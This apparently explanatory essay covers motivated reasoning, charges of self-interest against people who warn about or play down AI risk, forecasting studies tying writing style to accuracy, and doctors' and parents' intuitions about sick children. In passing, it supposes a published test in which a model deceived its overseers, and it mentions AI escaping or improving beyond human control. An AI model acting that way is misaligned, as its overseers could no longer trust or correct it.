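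Kunda tried to rule out this kind of explanation in a study of coffee drinkers. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Among women, heavy consumers were less convinced than light consumers, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Among men there was no such difference, although men who drink a lot of coffee presumably have much the same beliefs about it as women who do. So the people who doubted the article were those who had something to fear from it. Kunda and Sherman later found that heavy consumers were also harsher about the methods of research that linked caffeine to disease. These consumers could still tell the strong parts of the research from the weak parts, but rated all of them somewhat lower.

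### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The most famous experiment in the field is a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favor and half against. Each student then read about two studies the researchers had made up, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study used figures over time and the other compared neighboring states, and the researchers varied which method supported which conclusion.

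The students first saw only a study's result and said how much it had changed their views. They then read about its methods, along with criticisms and replies, and rated, on scales from −8 to 8, how well the researchers had conducted it and how convincing it was. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The ratings of how well each study had been conducted were as follows.

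| Group | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, 24 supporters | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 1979, 24 opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Replication, 50 supporters | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| Replication, 68 opponents | −0.56 | 2.25 |

Both times, each side rated the study that agreed with it more highly. In 1979 the students also said that reading the two studies had strengthened their views. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favor of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence makes opposing sides disagree more.

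Guess and Coppock accept the 1979 study's numbers but not its conclusion. Every student in that study read both pieces of research, so there was no comparison group to show the evidence's effect. The students also estimated their own change of mind, which people may not be good at. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. They report that no replication comparing attitudes before and after the experiment found people moving apart. A later note, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, corrects eight mistakes in their paper, none of which affects this finding.

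The original results weakly suggest the same thing. When the students had seen only the results, both sides moved towards whatever each study found. Supporters moved 1.3 points towards capital punishment after the favorable result and 0.7 away from it after the unfavorable one, and opponents moved 0.4 towards it and 0.9 away. The two sides diverged only after the researchers gave them criticisms to use. Kunda took this as support for her account, since people accepted unwelcome evidence until they had a way to refute it.

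Other large studies also found that evidence rarely backfires. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) found that people with moderate views occasionally became more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Wood, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, chosen because corrections might strengthen false beliefs about them. No correction did so. These results give some reason to expect that good evidence of danger will make skeptics more worried and good evidence of safety will make worried people less so, even if both groups complain about the methods.

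### What unbiased people would do

The ratings in the table look like bias, but people with no wishes at all could have produced them. Suppose two people read a study that found no deterrent effect. One of them thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters murder, and the other thinks it 20% likely. Both give the study an even chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one gets it right half the time. For the first person, the probability that the study is sound is now

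$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{0.5 \times (0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1)}{0.5 \times (0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1) + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.34$$

For the second person it is about 0.60. They disagree about the study's quality because a surprising result is some evidence that something went wrong, and the result surprises only one of them. Both should still move towards the result. The first person's belief in deterrence falls from 80% to 63%, and the second's from 20% to about 10%. If they then read an equally good study with the opposite result, both should return to their original beliefs.

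Kunda acknowledged that prior beliefs might explain the 1979 ratings. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, built a formal model to work out when such results are evidence of bias. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people's views can move further apart even when they evaluate the evidence without bias. For example, someone may favor the death penalty because of figures over time, and trust that kind of study more than comparisons between states. If they read one of each, and the one they trust more supports their view, they should become more confident. An opponent with the reverse history should become more confident in the opposite view. The 1979 researchers varied which method supported which side to guard against this particular explanation, but people may differ in many other relevant beliefs.

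In 2020 the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand applied the objection to experiments on political reasoning in general. Researchers typically show Democrats and Republicans a study whose conclusion is randomly chosen to favor the left or the right, then compare their reactions. Only the conclusion is random. Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already believe, and the comparison can't show which difference explains their reactions. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), which found that people rate arguments for their own side as stronger, has the same problem.

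Peter Ditto, who ran the test-strip experiment, later pooled many studies of partisan bias, but critics doubted that the studies showed bias at all. Part of his reply, in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019), was that scientists and laypeople regard such studies as demonstrations of bias. This is a weak reply, because a widely shared interpretation can be wrong, and many people accepted the usual interpretation of the 1979 study too readily.

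Better designs try to keep prior beliefs from affecting the results. In one, devised by an economist, people first answer a factual question with a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the true answer is higher, or that it is lower, and judge whether the message came from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Because they consider the two directions equally likely, the message gives them no evidence about its source. People still tended to trust the message more when it suited their politics. This is good evidence that wishes influence judgment, even after allowing for what people already believe.

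In *Morally offensive scientific findings* (Clark, 2026), 7,040 people across five experiments read research abstracts that differed only in how morally welcome their conclusions were. People who found a conclusion offensive were more likely to say that the writing was incomprehensible and that research couldn't answer the question. Prior beliefs are a poor explanation for the complaint about the writing, since a surprising sentence is no harder to read than an expected one. But the experiments didn't assign people to be offended, so those who were may have differed from the rest in other ways.

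### Whether clever people do it more

Kahan and three colleagues proposed that skill with numbers makes political bias worse, an idea they called *motivated numeracy*. They showed 1,111 Americans a small table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, 223 of the patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The improvement rate was 75% with the cream and 84% without it, but many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works. In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Within each version, half of the participants saw the outcomes swapped.

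People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the gun question, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. People with weak number skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when that answer suited their politics, and for people with strong skills the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and his colleagues inferred that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

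Later and larger studies have not confirmed this. In a preregistered replication, Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) found little evidence of the effect. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. People may still answer more accurately when the correct answer is welcome, but there is no longer good reason to think that the most numerate people do this more than others.

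This removes an easy reason to dismiss experts. If skill made people better at fooling themselves, the AI researchers who know most would be the least trustworthy, whichever side they were on. Still, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. He also warns that noticing it only in people one disagrees with may itself be motivated.

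### Charges against those who warn

The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", or seeking publicity by frightening the public about their products. In *Dear AI Companies*, he responds to an Anthropic report about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport says that if companies believe such warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe the warnings, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich their shareholders.

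The companies usually answer that if they stopped, less careful competitors would carry on, an argument that Newport mocks. Whether one company's restraint would slow the others is an open question, and a company could honestly believe that it wouldn't. But this belief also lets people keep their jobs, their wealth and a clear conscience. On Kunda's account, we would expect wishful thinking about a belief that is this convenient, plausible and hard to check. Newport distinguishes sincere executives from cynical ones, but doesn't consider that some may sincerely believe something because it suits them.

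Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, written in 2023 by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, makes two charges. The first is that fear advertises the product, because a machine that might end the world must be powerful, and power attracts customers and investors. The second is that for some campaigners, panic itself is the product. She notes that in 2021 the Musk Foundation supplied €3.5 million of the €4 million budget of the Future of Life Institute, which later organized a call to pause AI development. The reply to the second charge is that the belief may have come before the money. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone has a reason to work on the problem and, like someone who studies earthquakes, needs a salary to do it. Newport and Weiss-Blatt also have sympathetic readers, so the charge of seeking attention could apply to them too.

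The reply to the first charge is that warnings cost companies money. A firm that tells governments its product could be catastrophic invites regulation, which most businesses would rather avoid. If fear were good for business, the people who profit most from AI would probably spread it, but for years most heads of the largest technology companies did the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried.

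Some critics, including Yann LeCun, answer that large AI firms want regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. How firms respond to proposed laws is better evidence of what they want than what they say. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of the largest models. Their opposition counts against the claim that they wanted regulation. It also makes their warnings look less sincere, though someone could worry about AI and still think a particular bill was bad.

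Altman's record fits either explanation. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reports that he said at a 2015 conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By late 2023, when OpenAI was far more valuable, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If frightening people sold products, he should have done it more as OpenAI had more to sell. But a start-up needs attention and recruits, while a large company needs relaxed regulators, so someone acting out of self-interest would also have warned early and reassured later. He may also have changed his mind.

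### Charges against those who reassure

Profit is a more straightforward motive for reassurance than for alarm. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips, and his estimate of a 0% chance of disaster is what one would expect from a chip seller. Industries have good reason to deny that their products are dangerous, and some, such as lead producers, have done so for decades. One of Newport's readers cited fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business carried grave risks and worked hard to conceal them.

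People who say AI is safe can reply, as those who warn about it do, that they held their belief before they had a stake in it. Someone who expected AI to destroy humanity would be less likely to spend a career building it, so the industry will attract people who think it is safe. Huang and his colleagues might therefore be sincere, but this doesn't make their agreement with one another stronger evidence of safety, because the industry would be full of unworried people even if the danger were real.

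Nearly everyone would prefer not to die in a catastrophe, so, like Kunda's heavy coffee drinkers, they have a reason to find fault with the evidence that one is coming. She found that the effect depended on the risk being serious, and no risk is more serious than extinction. But a person who dislikes technology companies may enjoy hearing that they are reckless, and it can be satisfying to belong to a small group that sees a danger others miss. A wish for comfort also can't explain the views of people like Marcus, who doubt that extinction is near but worry about other harms, since those views aren't especially comforting.

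### What a motive does to a claim

Rejecting a claim because the speaker had a motive for making it is the genetic fallacy again. Whether or not Newport is right about the companies' conduct and motives, their systems could be dangerous or safe.

A speaker's claim deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests than when it serves them. As an invented example, suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability that a company's new system is seriously dangerous. If warnings hurt the company, it might issue one in 20% of the cases where the danger is real and 5% of the cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, and a warning raises the listener's probability to about 31%. If warnings sell products, the company might issue one in 90% of the dangerous cases and 75% of the safe ones. The ratio is only 1.2, and a warning raises the probability to about 12%.

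The same figures apply to reassurance. If warnings hurt a firm, most firms will say their systems are safe whether or not they are, so a reassurance lowers the listener's probability of danger only from 10% to about 9%. If warnings bring good publicity, a firm that says its system is safe gives up that publicity, and the probability falls to about 4%. Someone who thinks AI companies use fear as marketing should therefore be more reassured than other people when one of them plays down a danger. Dismissing a company's warnings as advertising and its reassurances as self-interest would be inconsistent, unless the company's interests had changed in between.

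These adjustments apply to claims a listener has to take on trust, such as an executive's judgment of how dangerous the next model will be. They matter much less when others can check the claim. If a company publishes a test in which its model deceived the people overseeing it, and outside researchers can run the same test, their results don't depend on why the company published it. The dispute over Anthropic's warnings about its Claude Mythos model was partly about abilities that outsiders could test.

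Interests can still influence which evidence is available to check. A company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and a campaign group chooses which incidents to publicize. Every published result may be accurate while the collection is still lopsided, like the cards that people turned over for a student they liked. The remedy is to look for the missing tests, and a known motive suggests which ones are likely to be missing. Tests in which nothing alarming happened are more likely to be missing if the company gains from fear, and tests with alarming results if it gains from calm.

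## Studies comparing the language of predictions with their accuracy

Forecasting tournaments let researchers test whether people who write emotionally are right less often than people who write calmly. Participants estimate the probability of an event, and many add a few sentences explaining why. After the organizers record what happened, researchers can score the forecasts and compare how accurate and inaccurate forecasters wrote.

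### Emotion in the writing of good and bad forecasters

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied Good Judgment Open, a public website with questions such as whether North Korea would fire another intercontinental missile before August 2019. They analyzed forecasts on 441 yes-or-no questions by the 2,284 people who had written reasons of more than ten words for at least five forecasts. Because people can get good Brier scores by choosing easy questions, the researchers compared each forecast with others on the same question. They then compared the writing of the 500 most accurate people with that of the 500 least accurate.

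Zong and colleagues measured emotion with a program that adds up scores for the positive and negative words in a text. They used the absolute value of the total, so an excited text and a gloomy one could both count as strongly emotional. The best forecasters wrote more neutrally than the worst, and the difference remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But significance does not measure the size of the difference, so it gives no likelihood ratio for emotional wording. Programs that score words can also rate a text as negative because its subject is grim, even if the writer's tone is neutral. Zong and colleagues rejected another program because it marked many sentences as negative that expressed no negative emotion, and the one they chose may sometimes have made the same mistake.

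The best forecasters also wrote longer reasons for their forecasts (69 words on average against 47), quoted outside sources more often, said more about the past and less about the future, and made more statements that a program classed as uncertain. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" were typical of good forecasters, and "it will be" and "he will" of bad ones.

Programs given only the text could tell whether a forecaster was in the best or worst group about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were right up to 77% of the time for the best and worst 200 people, and about 65% of the time for the best and worst 1,000, who included nearly everyone. Emotion can explain only a little of this success. A program using emotion, length, readability and parts of speech was right 59% of the time, while one using uncertainty, quotation and references to the past or future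 was right 65.5% of the time.

Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, analyzed 96,664 written reasons from the same website, most of them close to neutral in tone. They also read 400 reasons, half from correct forecasts and half from wrong ones, all from days when their program had misjudged the question. They found no logical argument in 62.5% of the reasons for wrong forecasts and 47.5% of the reasons for correct ones, so the lack of an argument had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of the forecast being wrong. When a program had everyone's probabilities, adding the questions and written reasons raised the share of days it answered correctly from 78.8% to 81.3%.

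### Emotion after a model has graded the reasoning

Language models can now judge reasoning better than word counts, which are a crude measure. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade 55,463 written reasons for forecasts from a tournament on world politics, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The model scored each text from 0 to 2 on each of 60 markers, at a total cost of about $400. The researchers recorded in advance which markers they expected to go with accuracy. They expected the two markers of emotion, one for positive feelings such as excitement and one for negative feelings such as dread, to go with worse forecasts.

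The researchers dropped positive emotion because it appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. Negative emotion was common enough to keep, but it was almost useless for predicting accuracy. They used a statistical method that keeps only the markers that help to predict accuracy, and it discarded negative emotion both for single forecasts and for forecasters' results over a season. In a version that kept every marker, negative emotion had a weight of 0.000 for single forecasts, compared with −0.024 for extreme confidence. For forecasters, its weight was 0.006, compared with −0.043 for oversimplifying.

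This looks like screening off, meaning that a reader who already knows that a text is one-sided or vague learns nothing more about its accuracy from the writer's dread. Emotion may still be related to accuracy when the reader knows nothing else. One marker that did go with poor accuracy was reliance on "fact-deficient, obfuscating generalities", and the definition given to GPT-4o included emotional language as well as broad claims without evidence. A passionate paragraph with no facts would probably have scored badly on that marker.

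GPT-4o might have remembered how the events of 2011 to 2015 turned out, which could have influenced its grades. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to 42,809 texts about questions that resolved in summer 2025, long after the model's training data ended. The correlation between the combined grades and accuracy was 0.16 for single forecasts (0.19 in the older data) and 0.46 for forecasters (0.51 in the older data), so memory seems to explain little of the result. The grades do depend on how researchers ask for them. When GPT-4o judged one marker at a time, it found a mismatch between the words and the probability in 497 of 500 texts, which is implausibly many.

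### Comparison classes and opposing views

A *comparison class* is a set of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. One tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June 20 and September 30, 2019. One forecaster guessed at Kim Jong Un's state of mind, writing that he goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another gave a starting point for a base rate, writing that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

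Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to recognize comparison classes from words such as "last", "average" and "highest". They used another program to score how far a writer weighed conflicting considerations, using clues such as the word "however". They applied both programs to two sets of forecasts. One came from a 2019 tournament with 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The other came from the 2011 to 2015 tournament and included 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters.

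People who used more comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18 in 2019 and 0.32 in the earlier tournament. People who weighed opposing views more were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Longer texts have more room for both habits, but both predicted accuracy better than length did. Giving more reasons for one side was a less reliable sign of accuracy than weighing opposing views.

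In the last year of the earlier tournament, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of what they wrote. A speaker's claim to have looked at base rates is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the base rates they give.

Able and diligent people may simply use comparison classes more, so these results don't show that the classes improve accuracy. The role of emotion is also unknown, because the researchers did not report it as a variable. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues acknowledge that a crude comparison class can mislead by grouping dissimilar cases, and that an unusual insight into a leader's mind will sometimes predict better. People who dispute whether AI could escape human control disagree about which past cases are similar.

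### When hedging helps and when it doesn't

The best forecasters on Good Judgment Open hedged more than the worst, but Zong and colleagues found the opposite among financial analysts. They collected 16,044 notes in which analysts estimated a company's annual earnings per share and compared the 4,000 most accurate estimates with the 4,000 least accurate. The notes with the least accurate estimates contained more uncertain statements and more negative words.

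The result for negative words may say more about the companies than about the analysts. The researchers measured the error of an estimate as

$$\text{error} = \frac{|\text{estimate} - \text{actual earnings}|}{|\text{actual earnings}|}$$

An analyst who is off by ten cents has an error of 5% if the company earned $2 a share, and 50% if it earned 20 cents. One estimate of $1.63 for the chemical company Olin, which lost one cent a share, was off by 164 times the actual figure. Notes about companies in trouble will naturally contain more negative words, and any mistake will look larger relative to their small or vanishing profits. Such companies are probably also harder to forecast.

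Zong and colleagues compared each estimate with the same analyst's average error, which removes differences between analysts but not between companies. Gloomy notes may therefore be less accurate because troubled companies are harder to forecast, and testing the programs on companies outside the training data does not rule this out. The association still gives investors a reason to allow a wider margin of error around a gloomy note. But it gives no reason to think that gloomy estimates are too low, because the measure ignores the direction of the error, and the estimate for Olin was far too high. Alarmed forecasts about AI could likewise be less accurate than calm ones about other subjects because people are most alarmed about the questions that are hardest to answer.

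Analysts may also hedge more about unpredictable companies, which could account for the reversal. Zong and colleagues suggest instead that skilled people hedge more than unskilled ones, but that any one person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. To test this, they compared analysts with one another and found that those who hedged more had smaller average errors, with a correlation of −0.24. With only 19 analysts, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

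Other evidence that good forecasters hedge is weak. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between tentative words and accuracy in the 2019 tournament, but the correlation in the earlier tournament was 0.03 and not statistically significant. Forecasting training in the earlier tournament made people more accurate but their language slightly less tentative.

In GPT-4o's grades, the strongest sign of a poor forecast was writing that something "will" happen or is nearly certain. Speculating about what "could" or "might" happen was also a bad sign. The best sign of a good forecast was agreement between the words and the number. The two disagree when someone calls an event certain but gives it 60%, or gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance but adds that we will almost certainly be fine. Calling an outcome inevitable or impossible was a mildly good sign after controlling for the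 other markers. Some tournament outcomes are nearly settled by the time people forecast them, so strong words can be accurate.

### The language of studies that replicate

A published experiment is also a kind of prediction, since it implies that other researchers who repeat it will find the same result. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, gathered 299 preregistered attempts to repeat studies in psychology and behavioral economics, and 42% of the attempts succeeded.

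The researchers first tried to predict which studies succeeded from facts about each one, such as its field, sample size, reported effect and authors. They measured performance as the probability that their model would rank a successful study above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.696 using these facts alone and 0.725 when it also used the study's wording. This small gain was not entirely dependable, as the wording improved predictions in about 70% of 10,000 random divisions of the data.

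Studies that replicated contained more numbers and quantities, longer sentences, and more words expressing certainty, such as "all" and "total". Those that didn't replicate were vaguer. They used "we" and positive words such as "strong" and "important" more often, and were more likely to follow the pattern of a story, in which tension builds and then resolves. Herzenstein and colleagues think researchers whose studies didn't replicate may have been working harder to persuade, whether or not they knew it.

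Failed studies also contained more anxiety words, but a count of these words can't show that an author felt anxious, even though the researchers controlled for each paper's keywords. The most common ones included "aversion", "fear" and "avoidance", which are topics psychologists study. The list of positive words has the same weakness, since it included "greater" and "positive", which are ordinary terms for statistical results. The researchers also tested dozens of word categories, so a few of the differences are probably due to chance.

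The scientists and the forecasters on Good Judgment Open were writing about different things, so the finding about certainty doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that more skilled forecasters hedged more. A scientist describing a finished experiment knows how strong the results were, and plain, definite language is appropriate if they were strong. A forecaster is writing about an event that hasn't happened, so very definite language is more often a sign of overconfidence.

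A little evidence also suggests that the same people write differently when they have better results. Six of the papers contained both a study that replicated and one that didn't. The wording of the two differed noticeably on 26 of 62 measures, 20 of them in the same direction as in the full collection. Six papers are too few for a statistical test, but the result fits the idea that a person's certainty, like their alarm, is informative when compared with that person's usual manner. Certainty is much less informative when nobody could know enough to be certain, and the largest claims about AI, both Huang's 0% and predictions of near-certain doom, are about events for which no experiment has been completed.

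Herzenstein and colleagues cite similar results from business research, which has linked overly positive writing to underperforming companies and fake reviews, and vague writing to deceptive financial reports. Like executives and sellers, AI companies benefit from making a good impression when they reassure the public, so an unusual amount of cheerful wording from them may be a reason for suspicion.

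### How much a sign is worth

Correlations are hard to interpret on their own. If accuracy and a sign of accuracy both follow bell curves, and their correlation is *r*, then the chance that someone who is above the median on the sign is also above the median in accuracy is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The likelihood ratio is *P* divided by 1 − *P*. The table below applies this to forecasters' averages over many forecasts. The last two rows come from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, who compared how well different signs predicted accuracy within a season.

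| Sign | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of above-median accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words, 2011–15 | 0.03 | 51% | 1.0 |
| Tentative words, 2019 | 0.17 | 55% | 1.2 |
| Comparison classes, 2019 | 0.18 | 56% | 1.3 |
| Weighing opposing views, 2019 | 0.20 | 56% | 1.3 |
| Weighing opposing views, 2011–15 | 0.28 | 59% | 1.4 |
| Comparison classes, 2011–15 | 0.32 | 60% | 1.5 |
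| GPT-4o's grades, combined | 0.55 | 69% | 2.2 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 | 75% | 2.9 |

The ratios are modest, and the best sign is a person's record of past accuracy, which has nothing to do with how they write. The ratios also concern whether a forecaster belongs to the more accurate half, rather than whether a particular claim is true. A listener who has only one forecast learns even less. For single forecasts, the correlation between GPT-4o's combined grades and accuracy was 0.19, which gives a ratio of about 1.3.

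The grades were better at identifying bad forecasts than the best ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade. Accuracy improved sharply from the lowest group to the third lowest, but hardly at all above that. A vague, overconfident argument is therefore a fair reason to discount a forecast, but a well-written one is little evidence that the forecast is better than average.

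People who read such arguments tend to reward features that are barely related to accuracy. In the last season of the tournament, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the written reasons. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's grades of the same texts. Length had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings but almost none with accuracy, and the raters gave little weight to extreme confidence, the most useful warning sign. People did better on the 2025 questions, where their ratings tracked the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o's grades did (0.19 against 0.16), though they again favored long texts. Readers are likely to overrate long essays on AI risk in the same way, whether the essays are alarming or soothing.

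### What the tournaments leave out

Some of these studies share data sources. Zong and colleagues used the same website as Kotamraju and Blanco, and both Karvetski papers used the tournament of 2011 to 2015. The evidence on forecasters' language therefore comes from only a few groups of people, most of whom answered similar questions.

About 70% of the questions in the 2019 tournament concerned politics and international relations, and 4% concerned technology. Questions stayed open for 97 days on average. A few concerned disasters, such as whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more would occur, or whether an Ebola outbreak would pass 3,500 cases. Claims that AI will cause a catastrophe concern events that may be decades away and have no close precedent, and a person could be good at one kind of question and poor at the other.

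Because disasters are rare, calm people can also look better at forecasting than they are. If ten unrelated disasters each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none will, and a forecaster who gave each one 0% will then outscore a forecaster who correctly gave each 10%. If dismissive people also write more calmly, a study of a forecasting tournament in which no disaster occurred would find that calm writers were more accurate on disasters. A study of a tournament that happened to include a disaster could find the reverse.

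Nearly all the writing in the tournaments was also close to neutral, so the researchers were comparing slightly emotional people with even less emotional ones. The results are therefore not evidence of how accurate people are when they write in a frightened or openly scornful tone, which matters most in the debate about AI. The participants were also trying to be accurate, whereas people who write about AI risk in public are often trying to persuade. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues recommend testing the same signs on media commentary and policy debates, where analysis and advocacy are harder to separate. Such a test would be more relevant to AI, but researchers would first have to turn vague public statements into predictions that can be scored.

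### Signs that writers can copy

A sign of accuracy in people's writing becomes less useful if others learn to imitate it. Suppose that 60% of good forecasters and 30% of poor ones mention a comparison class, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If half of the remaining forecasters in each group start mentioning one because it looks impressive, the shares rise to 80% and 65%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. If everyone mentions one, the ratio is 1, and the sign no longer helps to distinguish good forecasters from poor ones.

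In the last year of the earlier tournament, the organizers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their reasons followed a set of guidelines, including the use of comparison classes, and not on their accuracy. These forecasters increased their use of comparison classes about as much as those who received training. They also wrote about 21 more words each time. But their accuracy improved by only 0.04 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team.

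Language models make it much easier to imitate the language of accurate forecasters. Chen and colleagues used them to add emotion to arguments while mostly preserving the logic, and Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite claims about AI catastrophe in the style of a newspaper. A campaigner or press office could just as easily ask a model to remove the emotion, add a few hedges and mention an opposing view. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues published the definitions of all 60 of their markers, which anyone could paste into the request.

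Herzenstein and colleagues expect that their findings could change how scientists write, and they advise researchers to update the model as new replications appear. Before their study, the linguistic signs of replicability had been stable. A model trained only on papers from before 2012 predicted which later studies would replicate. The wording improved its predictions, but the scientists who wrote those papers had no list of approved words to follow.

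A writer can easily add "however" or "it seems" to a sentence, and readers can't check whether the doubt is real. A comparison class is harder to fake if the writer names the cases and counts how many turned out badly, because readers can look them up. Inventing cases risks exposure, while real cases give readers a base rate to use, whatever the tone of the rest of the text.

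## Alarms in medicine and public policy checked against what happened

People who explained their forecasts in tournaments rarely wrote in fear, but doctors and parents do feel afraid when they think a child may be in danger. They usually find out within days whether they were right, so medical researchers have been able to measure how well sincere worry predicts danger.

### Doctors who feel that something is wrong

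In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues analyzed 3,890 cases of children who saw a doctor in Flanders, Belgium, with an acute illness in 2004. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor noted whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness, and whether they felt that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that hadn't seen these answers then established which children had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection.

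Only 21 had. The doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, and six of those later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had felt uneasy about two of the six, and about 44 of the other 3,363. The likelihood ratio for unease is therefore

$$\frac{2/6}{44/3363} \approx 25.5$$

Of these 3,369 children, 6 (0.2%) had a serious infection. The rate was about 4% (2 of 46) when the doctor felt uneasy and about 0.1% when the doctor did not. Serious infections were so rare that, even with a ratio this high, uneasy doctors were wrong 44 of 46 times. But a second look takes little effort, and a missed infection can kill. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that an uneasy doctor examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague, and tell the parents what to watch for.

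The ratio depends on only six sick children, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7.9 to 82. The ratio would have been about 13 if doctors had felt uneasy about one of the six instead of two, and about 38 if they had felt uneasy about three. The researchers also counted doctors as uneasy if they were unsure whether they felt that way.

The doctors' unease added information to an examination that they themselves considered reassuring. The strongest triggers for it were a history of convulsions and parents who said that this illness was unlike any the child had had before. Family doctors see many sick children and soon learn which ones got worse, so they meet the conditions for trustworthy intuition. More experienced doctors felt this unease less often, but it was no more accurate when they did. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors had learned to include the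 triggers in their ordinary assessment. If so, the unease loses its value as evidence once the doctor can say what caused it, as screening off predicts.

The same feeling was a weaker sign in a hospital emergency department. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, 2019) studied 162 children with fever in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. A doctor's feeling that the child was seriously ill had a ratio of 3.1. In 21 of the 23 cases where this feeling was right, the doctor had also noted a recognized danger sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath, so the feeling can't have added much.

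The Riga doctors also recorded whether they felt reassured, meaning they sensed the illness would pass on its own. They felt this about 46 children, only two of whom had a serious infection. Their reassurance lowered the estimated chance of serious infection from 28% to about 4%, so it was stronger evidence than their alarm. It was informative because they didn't feel it about most of their patients.

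The result again depends on very few children, because doctors wrongly felt reassured about only two. The researchers also enrolled only 162 of the 4,582 eligible children.

### Parents who answer yes or no

In 2020, staff at Monash Medical Centre in Melbourne began asking the adult with each child, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" They asked before taking each set of vital signs after the child's first assessment. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to more than 24,000 children over 26 months. Of those whose parents or carers said yes at least once, 6.9% went into intensive care and 1.1% had mechanical ventilation, compared with 1.8% and 0.2% of the others.

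HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) reports that parents expressed concern in only 4.7% of 189,708 answers. Because staff asked repeatedly, 4,721 of the 24,239 children had at least one worried answer on record, according to *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website for children's doctors. These figures imply that about 48% of the children who went into intensive care had a worried parent, compared with about 19% of the rest, a ratio of about 2.6.

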